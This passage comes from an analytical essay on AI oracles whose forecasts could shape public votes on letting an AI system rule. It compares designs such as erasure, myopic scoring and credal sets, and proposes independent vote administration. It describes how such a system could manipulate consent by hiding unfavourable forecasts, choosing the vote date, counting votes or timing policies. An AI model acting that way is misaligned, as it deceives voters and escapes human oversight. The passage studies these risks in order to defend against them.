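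To turn this into a method, the designers choose a default way of behaving, and the agent learns whatever it would have learned by behaving that way. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition. If the designers had chosen walking to the father as the default, his answer would have been correct. For a forecast of consent, the default could be a system that nobody ever switched on, or one that ran a few hospitals for a year without campaigning. People might well vote differently in the two cases, so someone has to decide which vote counts.

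The remedy also conflicts with a basic feature of consent, which is that people who accept a government normally expect to be able to change their minds after seeing how it governs. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. If people's later opinions count, the system can influence those opinions, but if only the vote they would have cast without the system counts, they can never withdraw their consent because of something it has done.

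### What each design removes

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves in a vote on the system's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The reward for steering the vote through a hidden answer | The effects of answers people read, and of everything else the system says and does |
| Myopic scoring | The reward for making later questions easier | The reward for making this vote predictable |
| Consequence-invariant training | Any reward in training for the effects of forecasts | Voters' reactions to an honest forecast, and the aims of the system that uses the predictor |
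| Conditioning on a world without the forecaster | The forecast's effect on the imagined voters | Its effect on real voters, and the influence of whoever writes the prompt |
| Forecasts conditional on a decision | The forecast's effect through that decision | Its direct effect on the people who vote |
| Credal sets | The choice among self-fulfilling answers | The effect of the published set, and the designers' choice of baseline |

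Erasure protects a vote only while the answer stays hidden, so it works best if the operators hide every forecast of that vote. Holtman's version, which hides the answer only in the oracle's internal model, gives voters no protection because they always read the real answer.

Myopia suits forecasting better than governing, because a government has to plan years ahead. If one system did both, the governing part's objective would depend on the later effects of a forecast even if the forecasting part's did not. The operators would have to keep the two parts separate and make sure that the governing part could not choose or edit the forecasts.

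Consequence-invariant training has a similar limitation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* states that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor as part of a system that pursues goals. A ruler is such a system, and it could use true forecasts to manipulate voters.

Conditioning on a world without the forecaster suits the research Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because a good idea is just as useful if it comes from an imagined scientist. Consent to the forecaster's rule, however, has to come from real voters, so a prediction of what imagined voters would choose can't replace it.

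Forecasts conditional on a decision can't keep a forecast from influencing a vote, but they might help with an earlier decision about the terms of the vote. A committee could ask how many people would accept the system if it faced re-election every four years, and how many would if it didn't. If only the committee reads the answers, and it publishes only the terms it chooses, the forecasts can influence voters only through those terms. The forecaster might still mislead the committee into choosing terms that make the vote easy to predict, so the operators would need one of the scoring methods that prevent this.

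Credal sets don't remove the forecast's influence, and Heitzig accepts this. Accepting it is reasonable when a founder has asked about her own company. But voters deciding whether an oracle should rule them may not have asked it anything, and its influence on them is what makes their consent doubtful.

### Running the vote independently

If the system ran its own random draw, it could choose to hide only the unfavourable forecasts, and if it also counted the votes, it could make any forecast come true. So people outside its control would have to run the draw, keep the forecast, hold the ballot, count the votes and calculate the score. This is hard to arrange when the system already governs, since it may pay these people or decide who replaces them.

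Sealing a forecast also doesn't hide it from the system that made it. Suppose acceptance of the system's rule varies between 42 and 52 per cent over the year. If the system can choose the date of the vote, it will pick a time when acceptance reaches 52 per cent, even though a majority might refuse in most other months. A date fixed in advance by law would prevent this, but the system could still time its most popular policies around that date.

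One could object that voters are entitled to see the forecast, because consent is supposed to be informed and an official who knows the likely result but keeps it secret treats voters as people to manage. With three options on the ballot, a voter may also need to know which two have a chance of winning. But in a yes-or-no vote, the forecast only predicts how other people will vote and gives no information about how the system would govern.

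In an article published by the Center for Politics, a forecaster who gave Hillary Clinton a 98 per cent chance of winning in 2016 concludes that marketing such forecasts to the general public is at best a disservice. The case for withholding a forecast until the polls close is stronger when the forecaster is also the candidate rather than an outsider. Voters could still see all the information the system has about its own record, including its failures, and the full terms on which it would rule.

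### Uses that do not establish a mandate

The operators could seal a forecast until after the vote, then use it to help detect fraud. If an independent forecaster expected 45 per cent acceptance and the official count is 80 per cent, either the forecaster was badly wrong or something changed the result, and officials should find out which. The forecast could trigger a recount or an inquiry, but it shouldn't overturn the count, because a losing side could then use a bad forecast to cancel a fair vote.

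A second use is to measure how strongly forecasts affect voters. Suppose 200 districts vote, and the operators publish a national forecast of 45 per cent in a random half of them. If voters follow the consent curve, 37.5 per cent accept in those districts and 45 per cent in the others. If district results have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a gap of 7.5 points would be easy to detect, but a gap of 2 points could be chance. In a third group of districts, the operators could announce only that a sealed forecast exists, which would test whether Naito and Shirado's result extends to voting.

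The measured gap would probably be too small, because news travels between districts. The experiment would also measure only how people react to a forecast of 45 per cent, not to one of 80 per cent. It could change the result of a close vote, so it should be run in a non-binding ballot.

A forecaster with no stake in the result would suit either use better than the system whose rule is in question. The operators could choose one from a different organisation and train it without regard to the effects of its forecasts. Giving the two systems different names would not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company that supplied the forecaster, the proposed ruler and the assistants that voters ask for advice would have a stake in all three.

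Finally, a forecast could be used to rule out a mandate but not to establish one. If it predicted that most people would refuse, the system would not take power. If it predicted that most would accept, people would still have to vote. A forecaster that wanted the system to rule would then gain much less by exaggerating support, because a high forecast could only lead to a vote. A forecaster that opposed the system could block it with a false low forecast, but the country would keep its existing government and could ask again later, whereas a mistaken acceptance might be impossible to undo. Holtman points out that people who ask an oracle about risks want to prevent what it predicts. Similarly, a forecast of refusal might lead the system's designers to offer better terms.

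Even this rule can leak the forecast. If officials hold a vote only after a favourable forecast, everyone can infer from the announcement of a vote that the forecaster expects a majority. On the consent curve, that inference could help to produce one. Officials can weaken the signal by sometimes holding a vote after an unfavourable forecast. Suppose half of all forecasts are favourable, and officials toss a coin after each unfavourable one to decide whether to hold a vote. When they announce a vote, the chance that the forecast was unfavourable is then one in three. The extra votes would also show whether people refuse when the forecaster predicts they will.
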